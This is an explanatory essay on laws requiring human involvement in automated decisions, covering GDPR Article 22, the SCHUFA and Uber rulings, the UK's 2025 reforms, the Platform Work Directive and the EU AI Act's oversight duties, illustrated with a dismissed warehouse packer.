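# Laws that keep humans in AI-assisted decisions: how they work, what they cost and how they affect competition between jurisdictions

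## What it means to require a human in the loop

A human-in-the-loop law is any legal rule that requires a person to take, approve, oversee or review a decision that an automated system makes or shapes. Most such rules cover consequential decisions, which have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as whether a worker keeps a job or whether an insurer pays for an operation. France passed the first well-known rule of this kind in the 1970s, and many American state legislators have taken up the idea since 2025.

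Suppose a warehouse company buys software that scores its staff on speed, attendance and complaints, and the software recommends dismissing a packer. The firm that built the software is the provider, and the warehouse company, which uses it to make decisions, is the deployer. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reports in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that it heard about similar AI systems, which flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

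A law can require human involvement at several points in the packer's case. The earliest is before the decision, when a manager looks into the packer's record independently of the score. California's Senate Bill 947, a 2026 bill on employment decisions, would require this kind of review. Khan (2026) explains in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* that the reviewer would have to corroborate the recommendation and compile separate evidence about the worker. According to the business news site PYMNTS, manager evaluations and witness interviews would qualify as evidence.

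A legislature can instead require a person to approve the decision, so that the dismissal has no effect until a manager signs it. A 2026 Washington State law similarly requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health insurance benefit. Alternatively, the software may send dismissal notices on its own while a supervisor monitors it and can stop any notice that looks wrong.

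The last point at which a law can require a human is the appeal, when the packer has already lost the job and asks for a person to look again. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform may automate the removal of material but needs appropriately qualified staff at the complaint stage, as Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto point out in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025).

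### In the loop and on the loop

Lawyers and engineers often call all of these arrangements "human in the loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price deliberately use the phrase this broadly in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), for anyone involved in a particular decision, whether or not they are good at the job. In a narrower usage, a human is in the loop when a decision cannot take effect until a person has acted on it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

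*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains this distinction in causal terms. A person in the loop is a necessary link in the chain that leads to the decision, while a person on the loop is outside the chain but can redirect it. One practical test is what happens if the person does nothing. If the warehouse manager is on holiday and misses an email that says "Click here to approve this dismissal", the packer keeps the job. If the email says "This dismissal will proceed at 5 p.m. unless you object", the packer is out of work by evening, even though the manager and the evidence are the same. Engineers have long ranked automation on a numbered scale that puts these two designs next to each other, at levels 5 and 6. Baum and Laux argue that the designs differ in kind, although on the scale they are only one increment apart.

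Under their test, a person whose sign-off is compulsory is a gate, however routine the signing has become. A supervisor who checks the day's dismissals overnight, before the notices go out, is also a gate because she can still stop each one. A supervisor who reads last week's log on a Friday can only change how the software treats the next packer. Baum and Laux also count a person who sets limits in advance, for instance by forbidding the software to count sick leave, if that person can inspect the results and revise the limits. An appeal fits the scheme less neatly because, although it is corrective, it begins only if the packer complains, and by then the wages have stopped.

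A human in the loop may still do no good. A manager who approves forty dismissals in ten minutes is a gate in the full causal sense, but is also rubber-stamping, or approving a system's output without examining the case. Meaningful review needs a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Lawyers therefore define a solely automated decision as one taken without meaningful human involvement, so a decision with only a token signature still counts as solely automated. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. On their reading, the wording of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) points to a gate, while the EU AI Act's oversight rule calls for a working switch.

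They also distinguish reviewers who could have formed their judgment by other means from those who see the case only through the system. A shift leader who works beside the packer can judge the packer's work directly, but a regional manager who knows the packer only as a row on the software's dashboard has little to check the recommendation against. That manager is especially exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The California bill's requirement of separate evidence makes most sense as a response to this problem.

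### Why lawmakers want a person there

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a policymaker might include a person, and complain that policymakers rarely say which one they have in mind. This matters because an arrangement that serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

The most familiar reason to require a human is to catch errors, and the best-known example comes from Michigan. The state's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without any human involvement, the system flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, treated silence as grounds for a fraud charge, and then began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in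 every fraud determination. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what reviewers add, and a process that wrongly accuses people 44% of the time is still dreadful. But the argument for human review holds as long as reviewers notice things that the software has no way to know, such as that the packer's missed shifts coincided with a stay in hospital. A reviewer's departure from the software's output is called an override, and it can correct an error or create one.

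Respect for the person judged is a different kind of reason to require a human. In the strong version that Crootof and colleagues describe, a machine that decides someone's fate treats that person as an object, which is wrong even if the decision is correct. Error rates therefore cannot refute this claim. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has criticized it as "neo-Luddite". The weaker version holds that people deserve a chance to be heard and to receive reasons, and that a human is at present the best means of providing this. Both versions have trouble with the manager who clicks without reading, because it is hard to see how the packer receives more respect from that manager than from the software.

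Another reason to require a human is accountability. If the packer's dismissal was unlawful, somebody should have to answer for it, and "the computer decided" should not work as a defence. A named person can fairly be held responsible if they had the power, information and time to decide otherwise. The problem arises when the named person lacks that power. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame instead of the system and its makers. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen known crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. Some American legislators have noticed the danger. Khan describes a California bill that would shield health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

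Lawmakers who require a human in order to protect jobs need not care how well that person decides. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role. Nevada, for example, prohibits replacing school mental health counselors with AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*. Another reason to require a human is to preserve workers' skills. Khan warns that algorithmic systems can supplant workers' judgment, which leads to deskilling, a loss of authority and eventually lower pay. People keep the ability to judge cases by judging them, so if managers stop doing so, the company will in time have nobody who can tell when the software has gone wrong. Baum and Laux make a similar point, drawing on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's old finding that automation often leaves people with the harder part of a task and less practice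 at it. On this view, a law that protects the skill also protects the ability to correct errors later, but only if the reviewers really do the judging.

Another reason to require a human, absent from the list of nine, is that it can help people keep their influence over institutions. Governments and companies must treat people tolerably in part because they need people to carry out their decisions. Officials can refuse an order, clerks can delay it, and employees can resign or talk to a newspaper. If the law requires signatures, an employer who wants to dismiss four hundred workers for joining a union must find managers willing to sign. Software removes that obstacle without anyone voting to remove it. The gradual disempowerment argument holds that people could lose their influence bit by bit as institutions stop needing them. Its proponents therefore have grounds to want a person in the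 process even where the machine decides better. But a required signature gives people leverage only if the signer is free to refuse, and a manager whose own job depends on agreeing with the software probably is not.

### From the French law of 1978 to the present bills

The first of these laws grew out of a French scandal over government records. In early 1974 the public learned of SAFARI, a government project to link official records on citizens through a single identifier. The prime minister banned new linkages made without his authorisation, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) looked for actual harms and found few. For example, private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but had not yet automated their files. The commission still recommended acting, because it expected most protective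 measures to take effect only gradually.

The French government's 1976 bill covered courts and public authorities, and Parliament extended it to private decisions. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing any decision that assesses human conduct on an automated profile of the person. Administrative and private bodies may use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for their decision. Article 3 gives people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The text became law in 1978.

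Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, examined the parliamentary report to find out what the legislators feared. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States. They worried that decisions would lose their humane character and that officials would flee from responsibility when faced with the computer, though they conceded that human decisions are fallible too. Almost fifty years ago, when the machines in question hardly existed, legislators had therefore already raised most of the reasons given in today's debates.

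Few countries followed. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty of 1981 did not mention automated decisions, and Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, counts fewer than a handful of national laws with such a rule before 1995. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on an automated profile. Its officials argued that people would lose any influence over decisions that institutions made from their "data shadow". In a legislative memorandum of 1992, they also warned of what is now called automation bias. They wrote that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

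The European Parliament and the member states' governments added exceptions, such as one for contracts, before the proposal became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article gave every person a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" of data to evaluate personal aspects. The first such aspect the text lists is performance at work, so the drafters had someone like the packer in mind.

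Article 15 was weaker than it looked. Bygrave observes that member states could leave it to individuals to invoke the right, and that a successful objection obliged the organisation only to review its criteria critically, not to change them. The article also applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which read literally covers nothing, because people write every program. Bygrave proposed instead that a decision is solely automated when no person exercises real influence over the result, even if someone signs it. During the drafting of the GDPR, which replaced the directive, the European Parliament tried in 2014 to extend the rule to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text of 2016 kept only "solely".

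The newer American bills mostly apply to specific sectors. Khan finds them in health care, education, journalism, criminal justice and other fields, with widely varying wording. Some require "involvement", some "oversight" and others "meaningful review". In health care, the law firm network Ius Laboris reports that several states in 2026 strengthened or clarified bans on using AI as the sole basis for refusing coverage. Other AI laws focus on transparency and disclosure, which is how MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) describes the laws on AI in employment that Colorado and Connecticut passed in 2026.

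### Two doubts

The first doubt is that human review becomes an empty formality. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop serve mainly to show that somebody has done something. They blame what they call the "slap a human in it" approach, in which lawmakers assume that a person and a machine will combine the strengths of both. The pair may well combine the weaknesses instead. They offer no count of such cases, but the drafting of some bills supports their suspicion. Khan describes versions in which any human review of a document releases a business from the duty to disclose that it used AI, which gives the business a strong incentive to make the review as quick as possible.

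The second doubt is economic. Reviewers need wages and their work takes time, so a place that requires them may lose business to one that does not. Politicians take this risk seriously. The European Commission has begun to simplify its digital rules with the stated aim of cutting red tape, and technology companies in the United States are lobbying for federal law to override the states' rules, PYMNTS reports. The Joint Committee on Human Rights takes the other side and quotes a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." People can share this view of what growth is for without knowing what a given rule costs.

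The two doubts also conflict, because the rules that are hardest to reduce to a formality are likely to be the most expensive to obey. A manager who clicks through forty dismissals in ten minutes costs the warehouse company almost nothing, while one who interviews witnesses may need a day for the packer alone. Whether that expense puts the company at a disadvantage depends partly on the law's territorial scope, which determines whom the law applies to. If a state's law covers every firm that dismisses a worker there, an out-of-state rival bears the same cost for its local staff and avoids it only for employees elsewhere.

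## Limits on decisions made by a machine alone

The most influential human-in-the-loop law is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Like its predecessors, it covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

### How Article 22 works

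An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out three conditions that must all be met for the article to apply. An organisation must have made a decision about an individual. The decision must be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work). And it must have a legal effect on that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect. Being refused a loan usually is not, because nobody has a legal right to borrow. However, the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. A film recommendation would normally have neither kind of effect.

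A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

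Baum and Laux read the basic rule as requiring human involvement before a decision is made, but the contract and consent exceptions let a machine decide first and give the person a right to human review afterwards. The scope of the contract exception depends on the word "necessary", which the EU's data protection authorities read narrowly in joint guidelines of 2018. If a less intrusive method would work just as well, automation is not necessary. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one job might need software for the first sift. A bank with a few dozen loan applications a day would find it harder to make that argument.

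The ban applies even if nobody objects. The text grants a "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, which could have meant that a decision stands until someone complains, as Bygrave had warned about the 1995 version. The EU's highest court rejected that reading in 2023. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, describes the result as a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke.

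### How a token reviewer changes the result

Suppose a bank's software refuses 900 loan applications a day with no human involvement. The bank needs one of the exceptions. If it relies on contract or consent, it must offer human intervention to everyone it turns down. Whichever exception it uses, it must also give them meaningful information about the logic of the system. If the bank hires a clerk to press "confirm" on each refusal, at thirty seconds a case, the clerk finishes in seven and a half hours. If the clerk counts as human involvement, the bank avoids all of those duties by paying one salary. The applicants are then worse off than before, because the clerk does not examine their applications and they have lost the right to have someone else do so.

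The 2018 guidelines were meant to prevent this. They stated that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and they called for something close to meaningful review.

Guidelines do not bind courts, however, and an applicant who has only a refusal letter does not know what the clerk did. Courts have so far used two methods to find out. One is to look at how often the human's decisions follow the machine's output, and the other is to make the company explain what its reviewers do.

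### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A bank relied on such a score to refuse a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. According to the law firm summary in TLT's *SCHUFA case*, she then asked SCHUFA to erase data about her and to explain how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

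If that argument had succeeded, Article 22 might not have protected OQ at all. It would not have applied to SCHUFA, which would not have counted as taking a decision, and it might not have applied to the bank, because a bank employee took the decision. The bank also could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023. It held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that such reliance on the score was enough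 for the rule to apply, even if people at the bank took part in the decision.

The CJEU thus avoided having to decide whether the bank employee had exercised judgment. It treated the production of the score, which involved no human, as the decision, and relied on the pattern of outcomes to justify this. A regulator can check that pattern more easily than an employee's attention, by comparing a lender's scores with its refusals. But the Court gave no figure for "strongly". A lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten might be exercising judgment or padding its statistics, and one that never departs from it might have examined every file and agreed. The Court also took the "almost all cases" finding from the German court, so another agency can argue that its own clients behave differently.

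The ruling matters beyond credit because employers and landlords also buy scores. However, SCHUFA was answerable under the GDPR because it chooses what data to collect and how to score it. If the packer's dismissal score came from a provider that only ran software on the warehouse company's instructions, the warehouse company would answer for both the score and the dismissal.

### Uber, Ola and the Dutch fine

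The Amsterdam courts asked more directly what the reviewers had done. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The drivers sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European head office. Uber replied that employees on a specialist risk team had investigated the cases, and in 2021 the district court accepted this.

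In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the employees' part had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualified these employees to judge the cases, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. In companion rulings about access to data, against Uber and the rival ride-hailing company Ola, the court held that Article 22 also covered other automated steps, including fraud scores and the allocation of rides. The most useful part for other workers is that Uber had to account for its reviewers, because a driver in Lisbon could hardly have proved what somebody in a distant office had read.

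In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and for giving drivers too little information about profiling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The fine is the second-largest ever under European privacy law, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed and that three earlier Dutch fines are also unresolved.

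The fine is a weaker precedent against token human review than its size suggests. Rijo writes that between 2018 and 2022 the software closed accounts with no human review, which is the easiest kind of breach to prove. In the earlier court case, Uber could at least point to a risk team. A cautious company might conclude from the fine that it should hire reviewers, but only the Court of Appeal's ruling requires those reviewers to play a real part in the decision. The penalty also came four years after the last of these closures, too late to help drivers when they lost their income.

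### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. As of December 2026, the EU has not adopted the change. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may take them. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

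Critics concentrated on the first part. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, made the same complaint in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were sympathetic. The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its rights-based wording.

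The second part would probably change more. A bank can nearly always employ people to assess loans, so under the regulators' narrow reading it struggles to show that full automation is necessary. The governments' compromise removes that obstacle too. Under the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. It would only have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The restored wording matters less than it appears to, because the CJEU already treats the current text as a ban.

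EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and its members have already tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Parliament should be ready in February. National leaders will therefore miss their own deadline, having called in March for agreement on the package before the end of 2026. The 2016 wording remains in force until the two sides agree.

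### The UK's replacement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which ministers defended largely as a way to help business, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These took full effect on 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. British legislation therefore settles whether a token reviewer counts as human involvement, a question that EU law leaves to guidelines and judges.

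Article 22B is looser. It keeps a ban mainly for significant decisions that use sensitive data, which need either explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground together with a substantial public interest. For other decisions, an organisation no longer needs to fit one of the three old exceptions, although it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Under Article 22C, it must then tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A future government could use that power to raise the standard or to accept a thirty-second check as meaningful.

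Much therefore depends on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Its consultation on draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026. According to the law firm Edwin Coe, the final version is due later in 2026, and a statutory code of practice will follow. Another law firm, Wiggin, says the ICO proposes a broad definition of "decision". This would make it harder for a company to pass off a refusal as a recommendation.

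The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions in recruitment, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Many called their tools "decision-support", although often nobody was meaningfully involved, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is across the economy, but it suggests that employers sometimes fail to involve a human reviewer by mistake rather than on purpose. An employer who believes that a person is deciding will not offer candidates the safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also reports inconsistent practice on meaningful involvement.

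### One loan refusal under both laws

Suppose the dismissed packer applies for a loan. A credit agency supplies a low score, the bank's software recommends refusal, and an employee confirms it after twenty seconds.

In the EU, the packer can challenge both organisations. If the bank refuses almost everyone with that score, the agency has taken an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling and needs an exception. The agency has no contract with the packer, so it must rely on the bank's contract, on consent or on a national law. In OQ's case, the German court doubted that German law provided a valid basis, and the CJEU left that question to the German court.

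The bank that refused the packer a loan will say that its employee made the decision. That defence should fail if the employee merely followed the software, and the bank will then have to argue that automation was necessary for the loan contract. If the bank wins that argument, the packer can demand that a person review the decision. Otherwise, the refusal was unlawful even if the score was accurate. The packer can also ask for an explanation. In a 2025 case about a refused mobile phone contract, the CJEU held that people may learn which procedures and principles an organisation actually applied to their data. The EU AI Act adds separate oversight duties for systems that score people's credit.

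In the UK, the packer has fewer grounds to challenge the refusal. The twenty-second confirmation probably does not count as meaningful human involvement, so the refusal is an automated decision. But if the bank used no sensitive data, it may automate the refusal without proving that automation is necessary. It must still tell the packer about the decision, listen to objections and provide human intervention on request. The agency is also in a safer position, because British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it. In an insurance example, the ICO treats the risk score as profiling and the use of that score to set a premium as the automated decision. By the same reasoning, the agency would only have profiled the packer, and the bank would be responsible for the refusal.

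If the EU bank can use the contract exception, the packer has much the same remedy in the EU and the UK, which is to have a human review the decision. If no exception applies, the packer can challenge the use of automation itself in the EU, but only the lack of safeguards in the UK.

If the employee had instead read the packer's bank statements, telephoned to ask about the lost job and been free to approve the loan, none of these special rights would have applied in either place. The packer would already have had a proper hearing, and these articles would not have given a right to a second one.

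### China and Brazil

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has a similar rule. Under Article 24, someone facing an automated decision with a major effect on their interests can demand an explanation and can refuse to let the organisation decide by automated means alone. The article has no exception for contracts, so the right as written is broader than the European one. But the person has to exercise it, and the article only implies that a human must then decide, without specifying who or how carefully.

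Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profile. The law does not require a human to carry out the review, so a bank can use software to review a decision its software made. The original 2018 text required a natural person to do the review, but the government removed that requirement. Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, and the president vetoed it, saying it would harm start-ups and the supply of credit.

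### Account closures under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive avoids the trigger problem by always requiring a human to make certain decisions. It covers people who work in the EU through apps such as Uber, whether they are employees or self-employed and wherever the platform is based. The decisions it regulates include restricting, suspending or terminating an account.

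Under Article 10, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes the worker equivalent harm. Neither consent nor the terms of a contract can override this requirement. The article's other oversight duties also cover systems that only support decisions, much as Colorado's broader trigger does, so a platform cannot avoid those duties by having a person sign off on the system's output. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive also protects these people from dismissal or discipline for doing so, which addresses the risk that managers will accept the software's output to keep their jobs.

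Article 11 adds a second human stage. The platform must give written reasons for closing an account by the day the closure takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Drivers like those who sued Uber would thus have a right to a human decision, reasons and a review without first having to prove that a machine had acted alone.

The directive does not define how much thought the human decision requires, so a platform could try to comply by having a hurried employee approve a list of recommended closures. The duties on competence and authority give a court grounds to object, but no court has yet had to decide exactly what those duties demand.

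National governments also have to turn the directive into law. Their deadline was 2 December 2026 (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*). The employment lawyers Parekh and Bell expected some countries to find the rules on automated systems difficult (*EU Platform Work Directive*), and the European Trade Union Confederation warned its members in a manual that the directive leaves governments significant leeway (ETUC, 2026). Delay hurts workers because a directive does not by itself create duties they can enforce against a private company. Where a government is late, a driver who loses an account must still rely on Article 22 and argue about whether the machine decided alone.

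## Duties to build systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates how providers build high-risk systems, and Article 26 regulates how deployers, the organisations that use these systems, staff them. The Act's oversight rules do not require a person to approve each decision, except for biometric identification. Both articles will apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

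The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the management of workers, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. A company cannot escape the AI Act's high-risk rules by adding a token reviewer, as it might try to do with Article 22 of the GDPR. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a listed system as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision. The reason, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, is that a reviewer does not change the system's purpose. Some listed systems can still qualify for an exemption, but not if they profile people, according to another law firm, Hogan Lovells. Software that scores job applicants will therefore normally remain subject to the rules.

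### The five abilities in Article 14

Suppose the dismissed packer and 3,000 other people apply for 40 warehouse jobs at a supermarket chain, which buys its hiring software from a provider. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), such software usually extracts facts from each CV, converts them into numbers, scores the match with the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then chooses from a shortlist. The packer scores 41 out of 100 and misses the shortlist of 200.

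The provider must deliver software that lets the chain's overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build the measures needed for this into the software or specify measures for the chain to take.

Overseers must first be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter using hiring software, for example, might need to know that it handles gaps in employment badly, and should be able to notice if it starts to reject everyone from one town. The software's provider may not know enough to explain this. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, studied hiring software built on another company's general-purpose model. The provider is responsible for the finished system, but the model's developer may not give the provider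 the technical information needed to show compliance, which leaves the recruiter with even less information.

The second ability is to stay alert to automation bias. Overseers need only be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning achieves this, even if recruiters still accept almost every ranking.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. Some hiring systems convert the CV and the job description into numbers and score applicants by how closely the two sets match. A recruiter who reads a packer's score of 41 as a 41% chance of doing the job well has misunderstood it, because a good packer with a badly written CV can score low.

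The fourth ability is to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", or not to use the system at all. The recruiter must be able to retrieve the packer's application from the 2,800 rejected ones and offer an interview. If the interface shows only the shortlist, the recruiter has the power to override rejections but no practical way to find the ones that need overriding.

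Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". The meaning of that phrase is fairly obvious for a machine tool but less so for hiring software, where it should at least mean that queued rejection emails do not go out.

None of this requires the recruiter to open the packer's application. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 requires a switch rather than a gate, so the rejection stands if nobody intervenes. The chain could comply with Article 14 and still make 2,800 solely automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR would apply separately to those decisions, and the chain would need one of that article's exceptions.

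### What the deployer must do

The provider's work achieves little if the overseer cannot do the job, so deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not mention time for oversight. A court could treat time as part of "support", but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, it does not protect overseers from dismissal for overriding the system.

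Article 26 also requires the chain to follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell the packer that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist the decision. Before using such a system on its existing staff, it would have to inform them and their representatives.

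Data Protection Report lists ways a deployer can also become a provider, such as putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system or creating an agent to sift CVs. If the chain's IT department builds such an agent from a general-purpose model, the chain takes on the design duties of Article 14 as well as the staffing duties of Article 26.

### The two-person check

Article 14(5) is the exception to the Act's general approach because it makes human confirmation a condition of acting on a system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If a shopping centre's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned shoplifters, a guard may not eject the visitor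 based on the match alone, even if data protection law allows the system.

The check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments can therefore remove it from some of the uses where a false match does the most harm. Under a narrower safeguard in Article 26, police who run face recognition on recorded footage still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the result.

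### What counts as effective oversight

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but it does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch, how many cases one person may handle or how often people should override the system when oversight is working well. In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained how to do the job, how to enforce the requirement or who the person should be.

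There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, because the same article governs exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and it requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". People could also game a fixed number. Recruiters expected by law to reverse 5% of rejections, for example, could reverse 5% at random.

Without a threshold, it is hard to verify that an overseer is able to intervene. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person would catch an error. The ability to intervene also fades with disuse when the system works well. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

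Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests a contract in which a provider of human backup promises to pay its client if the backup fails. Only a provider with capable people could afford to promise a large payment. The payment has to exceed the loss because failures are hard to prove. If a failure costs the client €10,000 and the client can prove only half of such failures, the promised payment must be €20,000 to cover the client's losses on average. Courts may treat the excess as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the need to maintain human skill as a reason to enforce it. Even if a court did, the money would go to the client, not to a rejected applicant. A regulator could learn more by asking the chain to slip deliberately misranked applications into the pile and count how many the recruiter finds, but the Act does not expressly require such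 a test.

### What records could show

Without such a test, a regulator has to rely on records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) examines what a record must contain to show whether a human was able to intervene. An ordinary log might show that the software rejected the packer at 14:02 and that its permissions allowed this. But unless someone had recorded the information separately, the log would not show whether any recruiter had the authority to stop the rejection at that moment, or how long the recruiter had to do so. Making the log tamper-proof does not supply this information, because it only proves that nobody has altered the record.

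Janssen deliberately makes a limited claim. A record with the right contents may still be false, and a recruiter with the authority and ten minutes to look may still not do so. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results. The argument is convincing without them, because nobody can read a fact from a record that does not contain it. By the same argument, the Act has a gap. It requires systems to log events but does not explicitly require the logs to show who could have intervened, which a cautious deployer would record anyway.

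### Standards and guidance

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas, including human oversight and logging. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement.

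The oversight standard is still a draft. Germany's consultation on it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), closed on 7 October 2026. The draft logging standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, entered the consultation stage in May. According to the scope statement in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the oversight standard is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. The standard may therefore help the software provider more than the supermarket chain, which has to decide how many recruiters to employ.

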